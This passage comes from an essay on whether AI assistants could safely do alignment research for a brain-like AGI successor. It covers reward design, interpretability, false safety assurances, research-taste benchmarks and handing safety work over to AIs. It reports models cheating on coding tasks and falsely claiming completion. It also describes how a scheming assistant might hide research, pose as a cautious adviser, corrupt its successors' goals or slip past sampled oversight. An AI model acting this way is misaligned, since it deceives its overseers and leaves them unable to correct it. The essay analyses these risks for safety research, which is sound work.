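These results make it hard to keep classing language models with code editors and search engines, though Byrnes's example wasn't a prediction that they would fail at the Riemann hypothesis. The models found arguments that the best human specialists had looked for and missed, so whatever their limits, they can produce something new. The three-day run also bears on Byrnes's remark in early 2026 that language models were much better at tasks that take people minutes or hours than at tasks that take days or longer.

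The results leave his main claim open, however. People had stated each problem precisely, in terms that textbooks define and the models had learned in training. In March, Byrnes wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models, despite their achievements, had not come up with useful new conceptual frames. A proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of a proof, but it can't show whether the proof contains an idea that others will build a field on. A better test would be whether, over the next year, the models develop theories from their own new concepts that mathematicians find worth learning. If they do, very little of the objection will remain.

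Alignment also has no equivalent of Lean. Nobody can write a statement such as "this reward function will make the system honest" in a form that a program could check.

If the brain's core algorithm is like a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as Byrnes's comparison suggests, hard to find but possibly simple, then systems that can find the proof might also discover the algorithm. The proofs therefore make it more likely that assistants will be good enough to study brain-like AI but also, uncomfortably, that they will help to discover it.

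### The work a brain-like system would need

How much novelty the assistants would face depends on the task. Some of the work can begin on small model-based learners, which are programs that learn to predict a simple world and plan within it, but other work has to wait until the successor exists.

| Task | What an assistant could do now | What has to wait for the successor |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a reward function | Write candidates, train small learners on them and look for ways to exploit them | Finding the loopholes that only a much more capable planner would notice |
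| Predicting how learned goals generalise | Change a small learner's surroundings and record which goal it turns out to have | Testing goals that depend on concepts small learners can't form |
| Reverse-engineering human social drives | Compare theories with published studies, simulate the proposed circuits and suggest laboratory experiments | Checking whether the same drives lead to kindness without a human body or childhood |
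| Reading unfamiliar internals | Build tools and test them on small learners whose goals are already known | Interpreting concepts that the successor has formed for itself |

The reward function comes first because Byrnes considers it by far the most important place to intervene. Language models have written reward functions for simpler purposes for years. *Eureka* (Ma et al., 2023) gave GPT-4 the code of a simulated robot and a description of a task. The model wrote several reward functions, was given the results of training robots on each one, and revised the best. Its functions beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. A far more capable assistant could run the same loop on small learners today. But the researchers already had a separate measure of success, such as how far the robot walked, and finding such a measure for honesty or compassion is most of the problem.

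Small learners can show how a system learns the wrong goal. Suppose a learner always finds its reward at the right-hand end of a corridor. If the assistant moves the reward to the left and the learner still goes right, the learner has learned a direction instead of the goal its designer intended. An assistant could run thousands of variations and look for rules that predict the outcome. Those rules might fail for a system that can think about its own goals, and an assistant should say so when it reports them.

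### Human social drives as a starting point

Byrnes's own plan is to work out why people are sometimes kind and build something similar into the AI. *My AGI safety research* (2025) lists it as one of two rough plans he has had since at least 2022. In July 2026 he published his most detailed account of it so far, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*.

Byrnes proposes two main drives. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward works the same way when the friend is thinking about you, so you want people you admire to think well of you. Over time, this grows into pride in being a certain kind of person. He would leave out the hostile versions of both drives that people also have, which make them enjoy an enemy's pain or want to pick a fight.

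Sympathy alone would be dangerous, because a powerful system that wanted only to maximise pleasure might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Approval Reward is meant to counteract this, since someone who takes pride in respecting other people's wishes won't do that to them. Byrnes finds the two drives together very hard to reason about, and he worries about three failures in particular.

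The system might care about the wrong things. He thinks people recognise other people through innate cues such as faces, voices and touch, and then extend sympathy unevenly, some to flies and almost none to bacteria. An AI might be indifferent to humans, or might care enough about teddy bears to spend resources on their welfare.

The AI's good behaviour might also depend on the chance of getting caught. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone finding out and feels ashamed. A superintelligence could invent lies that nobody would ever discover. But people sometimes care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, so pride may not need a real audience that could catch them. His remaining worry is that the system's desires about the future will slowly crowd out its pride in behaving well.

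An assistant could begin to test the second worry now. Suppose a lie earns a small learner 1 point, and getting caught costs it 20. If p is the chance of getting caught, the average gain from lying is

1 − 20p

This is positive when p is below 5%. The assistant could train learners with different versions of Approval Reward while lies are easy to detect, then lower p step by step as they keep learning. A learner that was honest only to avoid being caught should start lying somewhere below 5%. If one stayed honest even at zero, the assistant could look for the part of the design responsible. This would still be a toy result, because Approval Reward depends on a learner's idea of what another mind thinks of it, and small learners have no real model of that.

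The neuroscience is more familiar work. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo and colleagues (2024) gave language models and 171 neuroscientists pairs of research summaries, one genuine and one with an altered result. The models picked the genuine one 81% of the time, and the experts 63%. Today's models are much stronger, so an assistant could probably judge which of two proposed social circuits fits the literature better and suggest the experiment most likely to distinguish between them.

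Choosing between two finished summaries is much easier than producing the theory, though. Byrnes worked for years on the circuit behind these drives and called the result a sketch. He describes his July notes as part of "a big interconnected mess of thoughts and ideas", which is the kind of material he expects language models to handle badly. But he has published the notes, so developers can train future models on them. A useful test would be to ask a model trained on his earlier posts to find a flaw in the newest one, and see whether he agrees that it is one.

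Experiments on living brains would remain slow even with very good assistants. Asking assistants to read so much neuroscience is also risky, because they might work out from the same papers how the cortex learns. Byrnes avoids discussing his ideas about that in public. Developers could reduce the risk by directing assistants to the hypothalamus and brainstem, where he locates the social drives, and away from the cortex's learning algorithm.

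### Translating a successor's thoughts into English

Whatever reward function developers chose, they would want to see which goals the system had learned from it, perhaps by having a language model translate its internal activity into English.

In rough outline, researchers record a language model's activity at some moment as a long list of numbers, then train a second model to describe in words, from those numbers, what the first is representing. To check a description, they can have a third model try to reconstruct the numbers from the words alone. If it succeeds, the description has captured much of the information in the numbers.

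Applying this to a brain-like AI would also require translating between its internal code and a language model's, because the same numbers would mean different things in each. The translation relies on both systems organising the world in similar ways, such as placing dogs closer to wolves than to bridges. Researchers could then match concepts by their positions relative to one another. They have already translated between the internal codes of different text models without any matched examples. However, those models had all learned from human writing, so they had more in common than a language model and a brain-like AI might.

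Jack Lindsey (December 2026) describes the state of the art for language models in *Interpretability team priorities update*. His team at Anthropic has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which has proved difficult, and towards safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic now bases monitors for its production models on such tools, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. These limits remain even though researchers have studied language models for years and the models' concepts come mostly from human text.

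A brain-like successor's thoughts would be harder to translate into words, for two reasons. It would keep learning, which could soon put a translator out of date, and it would form concepts that no language has a word for. A translator that had never encountered linear algebra might describe the thought of an eigenvector as "something about arrows", which would be true but nearly useless. A plan to deceive people would be easier to put into words, but its details could depend on concepts that the translator missed.

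The brain-like design might help, because programmers would choose its basic reward signals and so know from the start what those signals meant. An assistant could look for the activity that best predicts a particular reward and test which situations trigger it. If the activity that predicts user approval were just as strong for a deceived user as for a well-informed one, developers would have a warning before the system told any serious lies. Researchers could develop this technique now on small learners whose goals they had planted, so that they could check every answer.

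## Can people tell whether the assistants' alignment research is right?

When researchers plant a goal in a small learner, they know what an assistant studying it should find. They won't have a known answer to check against for a brain-like successor, so people will have to judge much of the assistants' research by reading it. They could be badly misled even if no assistant deliberately sabotages anything.

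### How honest mistakes could produce a false assurance

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, four researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI systems, describe how this could happen. They consider a plan much like Leike's, in which each generation of AI agents helps people find out whether the next is safe to use. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next agent isn't scheming. If the estimate looks high enough, people release that agent, and it helps assess the one after it.

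Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned about a convincing but wrong assessment than about the agents failing to find any way to align the next generation, because everyone would at least know about that failure.

How well people can check the assistants' research depends on the kind of task. Some tasks are crisp, meaning experts can agree on whether the answer is right, as with a mathematical proof. Others are fuzzy, meaning they have no clear criteria for a right answer. People judge some fuzzy tasks very well, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, even though they would struggle to write down the rule. The dangerous tasks are the fuzzy ones that people systematically misjudge. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and it took an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 to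 change their minds.

Physics recovered from its mistakes because experiments kept exposing them. In alignment, the experiment that exposes a mistake may be the release of a misaligned AI. Researchers can't put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm just to see whether it does, so they have to measure something safer, such as its answers to honesty tests or the behaviour of a weaker model. Their assessment then depends on a fuzzy judgement about how much those results reveal about the powerful system.

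Training makes the remaining errors harder to see. If reviewers reliably catch faulty statistics but tend to overlook doubtful assumptions, an agent that learns from their ratings will stop making statistical mistakes but keep making doubtful assumptions. Agents may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can see the name. Reviewers with far more papers to read may check each one less carefully, and some arguments may eventually be too strange for anyone to follow. Agents may also begin to design the metrics that other agents optimize, and a flaw in one metric would affect all the work that relied on it.

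Today's models already make errors of this general type. In their developers' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. But the testers knew the tasks were impossible, which made the false claims easy to spot.

### Ten papers with one assumption

Even sound papers can add up to a false conclusion if they share a weakness. Suppose people think a new agent has a 50% chance of scheming. Ten papers then report tests for scheming, all negative. Each test was certain to clear an honest agent and had a 50% chance of missing a schemer. If the tests are independent, a schemer would pass all ten about once in a thousand times, so the chance that this agent is scheming falls to about 0.1%.

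Now suppose all ten papers rely on one assumption about how such agents work. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the persona selection model, which treats training as the choice of a character. Say the assumption has a 10% chance of being false, in which case none of the papers could have caught a schemer. The chance that a schemer gets past n papers is then

q = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5^n

and once n papers have found nothing, the chance that the agent is scheming is q / (1 + q). For ten papers this is about 9%, more than ninety times the first estimate. A hundred more papers with the same assumption would leave it at 9%. One extra paper that didn't need the assumption, and was no better than the others at catching schemers, would bring it down to about 5%.

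The numbers are made up, but there are good reasons to expect this kind of overlap. Copies of one assistant have the same weights and training data, their reviewers have similar biases, and a young field has only a few methods. Work on a brain-like successor would be especially prone to shared errors. Training every assistant on Byrnes's notes would prepare them for the subject, but it would also give them all the same picture of the brain. If the cortex works differently, hundreds of their papers could be wrong for the same reason.

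Bowkis and colleagues also describe a plan that moves in small steps, so that each generation can do the research needed for the next. Moving from a language model to a brain-like AGI would be a large step, and people would have less relevant experience to help them notice errors.

Nobody has measured how often such false assurances would occur. The paper acknowledges that human research has the same weaknesses. Its reasons for expecting AI research to be worse are plausible but mostly theoretical, though the point about shared assumptions follows from simple arithmetic.

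### Good work for the wrong paradigm

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, uses "slop" to mean research that looks fine on a shallow review but is wrong. He thinks slop is more likely than scheming to lead to disaster.

He thinks most fields have a hard central problem whose solution changes the paradigm, and that small advances made before then seldom survive the change. He considers it extremely obvious that AI safety will go through such a change before superintelligence. An assistant could therefore produce research that is correct about today's systems and impresses everyone who reads it, but fails on the system that matters. To recognise this, people would need to understand for themselves which findings carry over.

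For example, suppose an assistant finds that adding stories about honest machines to the training data makes language models more honest. The experiments are careful, and other teams repeat them. The method may well work on a language model, which imitates its training data, but on Byrnes's account a brain-like AGI would learn from the stories what honesty is without coming to want to be honest. A reviewer who had only worked on language models might approve the method for both.

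Another researcher disputed Wentworth's picture in an online exchange, arguing that most productive work in any field is on small problems and that people often fail to notice that the central problem has already been solved. The researcher added that developers could keep using today's methods until they reach superintelligence, even if other methods would be more competitive, so that existing safety tools would still apply. Wentworth accepted that somebody could try this but thought it very unlikely to happen.

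That last reply doesn't help the bridge argument, which assumes that language models have been displaced. A partial answer is that the assistants would do new research on the successor, so they wouldn't have to stretch their old results to fit it. But they may carry over habits of thought from language-model research without noticing, and their reviewers may have the same habits.

### How well people and models judge proposals

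To catch slop, people need to be good at telling strong research from weak. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could do this, and also produced evidence about people. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for safety experiments, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it with a partner.

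Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion when they were also strongly confident. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the chosen answers to these pairs 77% of the time.

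The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the answer on 60% of the pairs at maximum reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. No other model did clearly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, luck can move a score by about ten points in either direction, so these results are too imprecise to rank the models.

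Some of the gap arose because the models focused on how well each proposal answered the question Opus had written it to address, although the instructions told judges not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs.

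Readers of *TASTE* also questioned its comparison of models with human researchers. One objected to the conclusion that models do worse, because the researchers had discussed their answers and the models hadn't. One of the benchmark's creators conceded that it would be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, too little for a considered opinion.

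A high score on the benchmark would show that a model can predict which proposals experienced researchers prefer. Such a model could usefully sort through thousands of ideas and pass on the few that an expert would want to see. But the score wouldn't show that the preferred ideas work, since nobody carried them out. A model that made exactly the same mistakes as the experts could score 100%, and it would lose points for correcting them. The proposals also concerned experiments on familiar kinds of AI, so the scores are little evidence of how well anyone would judge research on a brain-like successor.

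The recorded discussions show some of the reasons researchers disagreed. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a second reading can fix. In 23%, the two disagreed about facts that only an experiment could settle, such as how well a technique would generalise. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently.

Other benchmarks also rely on expert opinion. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,099 machine-learning proposals and used conference reviewers' scores as the standard for whether the method was sound. *IdeaTaste* (2026) adds a comparison with later research. It gave six models the literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals from them and compared these with papers from 2026. The models found the right topics and general methods but rarely the concrete approaches that researchers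 later used.

Experts then compared the AI proposals with the human papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human work in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Wentworth would expect this pattern, because good presentation makes weak work hard to spot. But these experts noticed the weakness, which suggests that careful human review can still catch a lot of slop in familiar fields. The comparison also favoured people, because their projects had all already led to a paper.

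### Starting with research that experiments can check

Carlsmith is more hopeful, mainly because some alignment research is much easier to check than the rest. The easiest to check is research whose results can be judged by a number, such as how often a model lies. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, people have to interpret the results, but further experiments can prove an interpretation wrong. He puts most experimental alignment research in this category, alongside biology and physics. In conceptual research, people can only think and argue, and they have a much worse record of reaching agreement.

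The division depends on how people can check an idea, not on how original it is. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it made predictions that physicists could test, so Carlsmith wouldn't call it conceptual research.

His plan is to automate the experimental work first and use it to get better at checking the conceptual work. Assistants could run many experiments on oversight methods. For example, they might keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other specialities could recover those results with the model's help. They might plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether listening to two AIs debate the argument helps those people spot the mistakes. They could also train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still grade, to learn how far to trust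 it on problems that nobody can grade.

People can judge how an assistant works as well as what it writes. A reviewer could trust a paper more if its author, human or AI, had a long record of pointing out weaknesses in its own results. Transparency tools might also help by showing whether an assistant was trying to inform its readers or only to please them.

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an expert-level alignment MVP without relying on major advances that nobody can test, but he expects the full path to superintelligence to require such advances. He is somewhat reassured that companies must solve similar problems to automate biology or business strategy, though a company whose strategy fails can usually try another.

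Assistants could also be useful long before anyone trusted their judgement. In another online discussion, one researcher guessed that AIs that can do week-long machine-learning tasks but have no interesting ideas could speed up safety work by a factor of five to ten. Someone replied that this would require such tasks to make up more than 90% of the work.

The plan is harder to apply to brain-like AGI. Carlsmith's examples of conceptual research include developing and criticising approaches that nobody can test yet. Most preparation for the successor is of this kind because the system doesn't exist, although experiments on small learners may settle some questions. Once somebody built a weak version, researchers could study many of the same questions with ordinary experiments. Preparation avoids the limits of a short window, as the earlier calculation showed, but people are least able to check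 this part of the assistants' work. Much less of it could turn out to apply than they expect.

### Training for work nobody can grade

For the reasons already given, developers can't rely on direct human ratings to train assistants to do this untestable work well. Bowkis and colleagues consider two alternatives and find gaps in both.

One approach is to train an assistant on a related task that people can grade and hope the skill carries over. The real task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the training task might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. But if those tests don't measure honesty, an assistant can learn to predict their results very well without learning anything about honesty. People also can't confirm that the skill has carried over unless they can grade the real task.

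The other is scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge the research. For instance, a debate between two AIs might reduce a long argument to one disputed step that a person can examine. Some steps would still require judgement, such as deciding how relevant an experiment on a small learner is to a much larger system. And according to Bowkis and colleagues, no existing method is good at recombining uncertain, overlapping pieces of evidence.

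They propose experiments on both problems. One team could hide errors in a collection of papers while another searched for them with AI help, which would show what kinds of error get through. Non-experts could use AI to judge work that specialists can also grade. An agent could also condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people would have time to check. Its score would depend on how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone.

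Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, thinks people can train an AI to find answers they don't know. In *Training AI to do alignment research* (2025), he responds to the objection that an AI trained by confused people will only repeat their confusion. He argues that graders don't need to know the right answer if they can recognise good ways of looking for it. They can reward an agent for changing its mind when the evidence changes and for identifying the important uncertainties. He says they should choose subjects on which they have no strong opinions, such as how student-loan policy affects university enrolment. He compares graders to the sweepers in curling, who influence where a stone goes without placing it on the target.

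Developers would then have several agents, trained under slightly different conditions, investigate and debate their hard questions. To check the method beforehand, developers could withhold everything published after 2020 from the agents and see whether they made accurate forecasts and rediscovered the main results in important fields.

Clymer's argument requires the agents to start out mostly earnest, roughly as human researchers are, and to stay that way as the work gets harder. This is a large condition, since he finds it plausible that AI will be badly sycophantic by default and says developers would need to make real progress on ruling this out. If the agents are earnest, he thinks the standard should be whether they reach better conclusions than people would reach without them. That standard is fair because no perfect adviser is available.

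Several readers thought the condition hid most of the difficulty. One argued that an AI might be neither earnest nor plotting, and instead have unclear goals that shift with its surroundings. Another said an agent could tell original research from problems whose answers the graders know, so good conduct on those problems might not carry over to original research. When a reader pointed out that slop is hard to distinguish from good work, Clymer replied that agents would learn to find subtle flaws insofar as people can identify them, but this doesn't address the flaws people can't identify. Agents trained under slightly different conditions would still share most of their training, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it looked.

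A harder version of his historical test could address Wentworth's objection. Language models already existed in 2020, so an agent that rediscovered later alignment research would be working within one paradigm. Researchers could instead train a model only on text from before 2017, when the transformer appeared, ask it how to align whatever kind of AI came next, and try its advice on language models. Such a model would be expensive and perhaps not very capable, but its successes and failures would be rare evidence about whether alignment research still works after a change of paradigm.

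### A reward function for a system that doesn't exist

Suppose an assistant proposes a way to keep a brain-like AGI honest. A week after a user approved the AGI's work, an auditor would show the user everything in the AGI's records relevant to that work, and the AGI would get its reward only if the user still approved. The assistant supports the proposal with a long report on small learners, and the report's conclusion depends on six claims.

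| Claim | What people could check now | What would still rest on argument |
|---|---|---|
| The code gives out rewards as described | Read the code and test it | Almost nothing |
| Small learners trained this way make fewer false reports than learners rewarded at once | Train several hundred of each and count | Whether the count includes every kind of false report |
| The delay and the audit cause the difference | Remove each in turn and repeat the experiment | Whether there is another cause nobody has thought of |
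| A brain-like AGI will respond as the small learners did | Compare learners of different sizes and designs | Most of it, until an early version of the successor exists |
| The AGI won't learn to control what its records contain | Have people and assistants try to tamper with them | Whether a far better planner would succeed |
| Work that well-informed users approve of is safe | Look for cases in which informed people later regretted their approval | Whether users could foresee the consequences of work beyond their understanding |

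Experiments could strongly support the second claim. If the learners made no false reports in n independent tests, we could be 95% confident that the true rate of false reports in tests like those is below about 3/n, or one in a thousand after 3,000 tests. More tests would lower this bound, but they would add no support for the claim that a brain-like AGI will respond in the same way.

An honest assistant could easily write this up badly. Its report might devote thirty pages to the learners, with excellent graphs, and only one sentence to the expectation that the results will carry over. Reviewers would spend their time on the graphs because they know how to check them. Ratings from such reviewers would have taught the assistant to write reports like this.

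A developer could require a list of claims like the one in the table, with the evidence for each and what would prove it wrong. The developer could also have a model from another company check the tampering claim, since that model is less likely to overlook the same weaknesses as the assistant that designed the scheme.

Part of the argument about carrying over can also be tested by experiment. Before the team trains a larger learner or one with a different design, the assistant records how often it expects false reports, and the team later compares this forecast with the result. If the forecasts were accurate across several sizes and designs, people would have some reason to take the assistant's forecast for the successor seriously. If they were accurate across sizes but failed whenever the design changed, people would learn, while mistakes would still do little harm, to give very little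 weight to the assistant's confidence about a new kind of AI.

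## What could go wrong when safety work is handed over?

While the assistants only assist, people check their work and may catch a bad reward function or a careless experiment. The handoff happens if the assistants come to work so fast, or on such difficult questions, that people stop checking the substance and rely on the assistants' judgement. The safety of the brain-like successor then depends on the assistants' goals and how well they reason.

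Suppose a company is preparing to train its first large brain-like system. If the assistants only assist, they propose several reward functions, try them on small learners and explain the results. People read the code, repeat some of the experiments, choose a reward function and decide when training starts. After a handoff, the assistants make these choices and tell people what they have done. The company could also hand over only some of the decisions, for example by letting the assistants judge which experiments matter while people decide whether to train. Honest but mistaken research is a danger in all of these arrangements, but after a handoff nobody outside the group of assistants is in a position to notice it.

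### Greenblatt's conditions

Ryan Greenblatt, who disputed Byrnes's short window, sets out what a handoff would require in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* In the handoff he describes, AIs would do virtually all the work of developing more capable successors, deal with outside dangers such as reckless competitors, and make the strategic decisions. People would still decide long-run questions, such as how to govern the Earth, and the AIs would have to accept correction and shutdown.

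He thinks this can go well only if the AIs aren't scheming and are aligned enough to keep trying their best on enormous, open-ended tasks whose results nobody can check. They also need good judgement where feedback is poor or missing, because they would have to foresee safety problems and decide when to slow down. Even a perfectly honest assistant could cause a disaster by training a more capable system too early.

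Greenblatt suggests, as a rough standard, that the AIs should match the best human safety researchers in ability and judgement, and be about as well-meaning as a group of relatively virtuous ones. Those researchers disagree about a great deal, but he doesn't think this rules the plan out, since the AIs could pursue several approaches at once and settle many disputes by experiment. But the AIs would have to keep meeting the standard for a long time. He imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies running at perhaps 50 times human speed for months, each doing a decade or two of human work. Left alone for that long, a group of AIs might talk itself into strange beliefs, as a group of people might.

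Tests can give only limited reassurance about this, because developers would have to use the AIs' behavior on smaller, safer tasks to infer how they would behave after a handoff. Greenblatt expects such tests to help developers improve their systems but not to provide a high level of assurance.

He mainly hopes that the AIs don't have to be perfect at the start, because AIs that are good enough will make the next generation more aligned and wiser than they are, and that generation will do the same. He calls this the "Basin of Good Deference". He is fairly confident that something like it exists but doesn't know how hard it is to reach. He guesses that the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks if they had a good start and a lead of about a month over competitors. That figure leaves out the chance that people never achieve a good start. He says that handing over in a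 rush "poses huge risks" and would much prefer to have more time.

### Why hand over to the weakest assistants that can do the job

Greenblatt argues for handing safety work over to AIs only slightly above the minimum ability required, rather than to the smartest AI available. He thinks weaker AIs are less likely to scheme and easier for people to oversee during training. He also thinks people have a better chance of recovering if weaker AIs turn out to be misaligned.

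He thinks the extra speed of smarter AIs matters little, because people would take longer to prepare for a safe handoff than the AIs would take to do the work afterwards. Suppose people need three months to prepare, and the remaining research would take them another two years without AI. Assistants that work 20 times faster than people would finish it in about five weeks, and assistants 500 times faster would finish in a day and a half. The whole project would take a little over four months with the slower assistants and about three with the faster ones. The slower assistants could also spend some time working out whether to hand over to something smarter.

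AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A rough draft of a supplementary roadmap, based on ideas from Greenblatt and a colleague, covers a less cooperative world in which one responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead of its competitors. It defines a threshold called Min-H, for minimum handoff. An AI reaches it when its general abilities would be enough to automate AI research and continuing safety work if developers aligned it and trained it further in a few narrow skills.

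Min-H measures only capability, so an AI can reach it and still be completely untrustworthy. When that happens, the roadmap's default is for the company to stop increasing general capabilities and spend most of its lead making the AI fit to take over safety work, saving the rest for the AIs to use afterwards. The roadmap expects real companies to do worse and go straight past the threshold. The handoff would then happen without anyone choosing it, because people would be too slow to follow what the AIs are doing. Even if a company followed the plan, the roadmap says, a takeover by misaligned AI might be the most likely outcome.

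Language models may also never reach the threshold. Greenblatt tentatively thinks a handoff doesn't require AIs that can learn a new subject from as little experience as a top human expert needs, since AIs can make up for slow learning with more data. If he is wrong, any AI fit for a handoff could probably become far superhuman very quickly, because it could learn from much more experience than fits into a human life. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to have a similar ability to learn, which he thinks language models lack. If a handoff does require this ability and Byrnes is right, the first system able to take over the safety work would be the successor itself, and language models could only assist. A reader of *AI 2040* also noticed that it mostly discounts the possibility that a small laboratory will find a new paradigm that needs little computing power. Such a discovery could lead to a successor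 before any language model had reached the threshold.

### Assistants that pass on their own goals

A scheming assistant would gain the most by influencing the goals of later, more powerful AIs. Those goals will depend on how earlier AIs train and test their successors, in a chain that starts with today's systems. The draft roadmap therefore ranks the corruption of future models as the most serious threat before a handoff, ahead of sabotaged safety research. An outsider could also have planted the assistant's goals by tampering with its training.

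A scheming language model would also have trouble passing its goals to an AI with a different architecture. If nobody knows how to give a brain-like AGI good goals, the model probably doesn't know how to give it bad goals that the model chose. It would therefore have a selfish reason to recommend delaying the AGI, which would make it look just like a trustworthy assistant giving cautious advice. It would also have a reason to do excellent alignment research but report only some of it. Good advice, or even good research, therefore wouldn't show that the assistant was safe to rely on later.

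Assistants can pass on bad goals without scheming. Suppose training has taught an assistant that good work is work people approve of. When asked to write a reward function for a successor, it might sincerely choose one that rewards approval. The successor would pursue approval much more capably than the assistant did, including by deceiving the people who give it.

People may be able to keep checking this part of the work. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes guesses that the human genome builds compassion and respect for norms into the brain with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of readable code. A person could read a reward function of that length in an afternoon, even if assistants had done years of research to write it, and would notice a line that favoured the assistants. But it would be much harder to predict what a very capable learner would come to want after years of being rewarded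 by an innocent-looking line, and people might still depend on the assistants' judgement for that.

### Assistants that mean well but can't pass on their values

Aligned language models might build a misaligned successor by accident or under pressure. One forum commenter argues that aligning the first AGIs has almost no bearing on the danger from later AIs. Language models may be decent because they imitate people, but this gives them no special knowledge of how to make a different kind of AI decent. The commenter accepts that people must survive the first AGIs to work on the later problem, but they would still need to know how to solve it.

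Another participant replied that aligned models wouldn't build an unsafe AI, because they would recognise that it was unsafe. The commenter answered that nothing in the way people develop AI guarantees this. Many well-meaning people already work on systems they don't know how to align, and well-meaning assistants could do the same. The commenter conceded that assistants might think fast enough to have a chance of setting up institutions to hold back dangerous research until somebody understood alignment.

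Kind assistants wouldn't solve the problem by setting a good example either, if Byrnes is right that a brain-like AGI can understand kindness perfectly without wanting to be kind. He compares such an AGI to a person with no social instincts who sees a man waiting in an ice-cream queue. The person learns that people who queue get ice cream, but will join only if he already wants some.

This argument shows that aligned assistants are not sufficient, but the bridge argument is only that they improve the odds. An aligned assistant that tries hard and fails can report that it doesn't know how to align the successor. A misaligned assistant, or one that mainly tries to please, might claim to have a solution even if it had none. An honest report of failure would be extremely valuable to a company willing to wait.

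If the company isn't willing to wait, or has already handed over the work, the assistants have a harder choice. Keeping each generation trustworthy takes extra work, which Greenblatt calls a tax, and this might be negligible or ten times the work of making the AIs more capable. Assistants with a small lead and a lot of this extra work could fall behind a reckless competitor. Greenblatt accepts that the overall risk may sometimes be lower if the assistants build a system more capable than they can confidently align, because it might be able to restrain the competitor. So even assistants that share our values completely might knowingly build a successor they don't fully trust.

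### Assistants that can't keep up with what they supervise

If the assistants build a brain-like successor, they may not be able to oversee it. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that AI-assisted oversight, in which weaker, trustworthy AIs check stronger ones, is unlikely to work in the next paradigm.

He doesn't know where the supervisors would come from, because he doubts that language models are competent enough and doesn't know how to make even a weak brain-like AGI trustworthy. Even if he had a trustworthy one, he would gradually stop trusting it as it supervised a more capable system. The more capable system's motives may shift as it discovers new options and new ways of seeing the world. To judge what that system was doing, the supervisor would have to learn the same things, which might change its own motives too.

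He also doubts that supervisors could save effort by checking a small sample of decisions. Suppose a brain-like AGI has spent six months planning a new company, and its supervisor examines one decision in a thousand. One of those is a decision to drop a supplier. Whether this is sensible or part of a swindle depends on what the AGI has learned over those six months about the supplier, the market and its own plans. The supervisor hasn't learned any of this, so to judge that one decision it would have to reconstruct most of the project, which is nearly as much work as checking everything.

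A language model is an unusual supervisor because its weights stay fixed while it works. What it reads about the successor can still influence it within a task, but developers can start each task with a fresh copy, so it is less exposed to the corruption Byrnes describes. But Byrnes also thinks the fixed weights prevent language models from mastering a growing body of new ideas, so developers may have to choose between a supervisor that stays the same and one that understands what it is supervising.

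Defenders of AI-assisted oversight reply that as AIs become more capable, more labour becomes available for overseeing them. In a forum exchange about superintelligence, one defender argued, much as Leike does, that each generation of AI would only have to align a slightly more capable one. As AIs did more work that people couldn't evaluate, they would also put more work into evaluating it. People would have to align only the first system, and the defender thought an AI that people could trust with year-long research tasks would be good enough.

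A critic answered that an AI like that would already be close to a solution to the alignment problem, since current models still cheated on programming tasks that take an hour. The critic also doubted that more labour of the same kind would be enough, because each new level of capability may bring a different kind of problem. An overseer that has learned not to make up facts isn't necessarily better at preventing flattery. In computer security, people have been fixing holes for decades, but new features keep creating more.

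Extra labour helps with part of Byrnes's objection. With plenty of assistants available, a team can follow the AGI from its first day and record why it makes each decision, so nobody has to reconstruct six months of work from one example. The team might use as much computing power as the AGI or more. This approach would fail if the AGI formed concepts that none of the assistants could grasp, and adding more copies of the same model might not help.

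### Ten handovers in a row

The plan of having each generation align the next has a weakness that is easy to calculate. Suppose the first AI is aligned, and each handover has a 95% chance of preserving this. If p is the chance of success at each step and n is the number of steps, the chance that alignment survives them all is

p^n = 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

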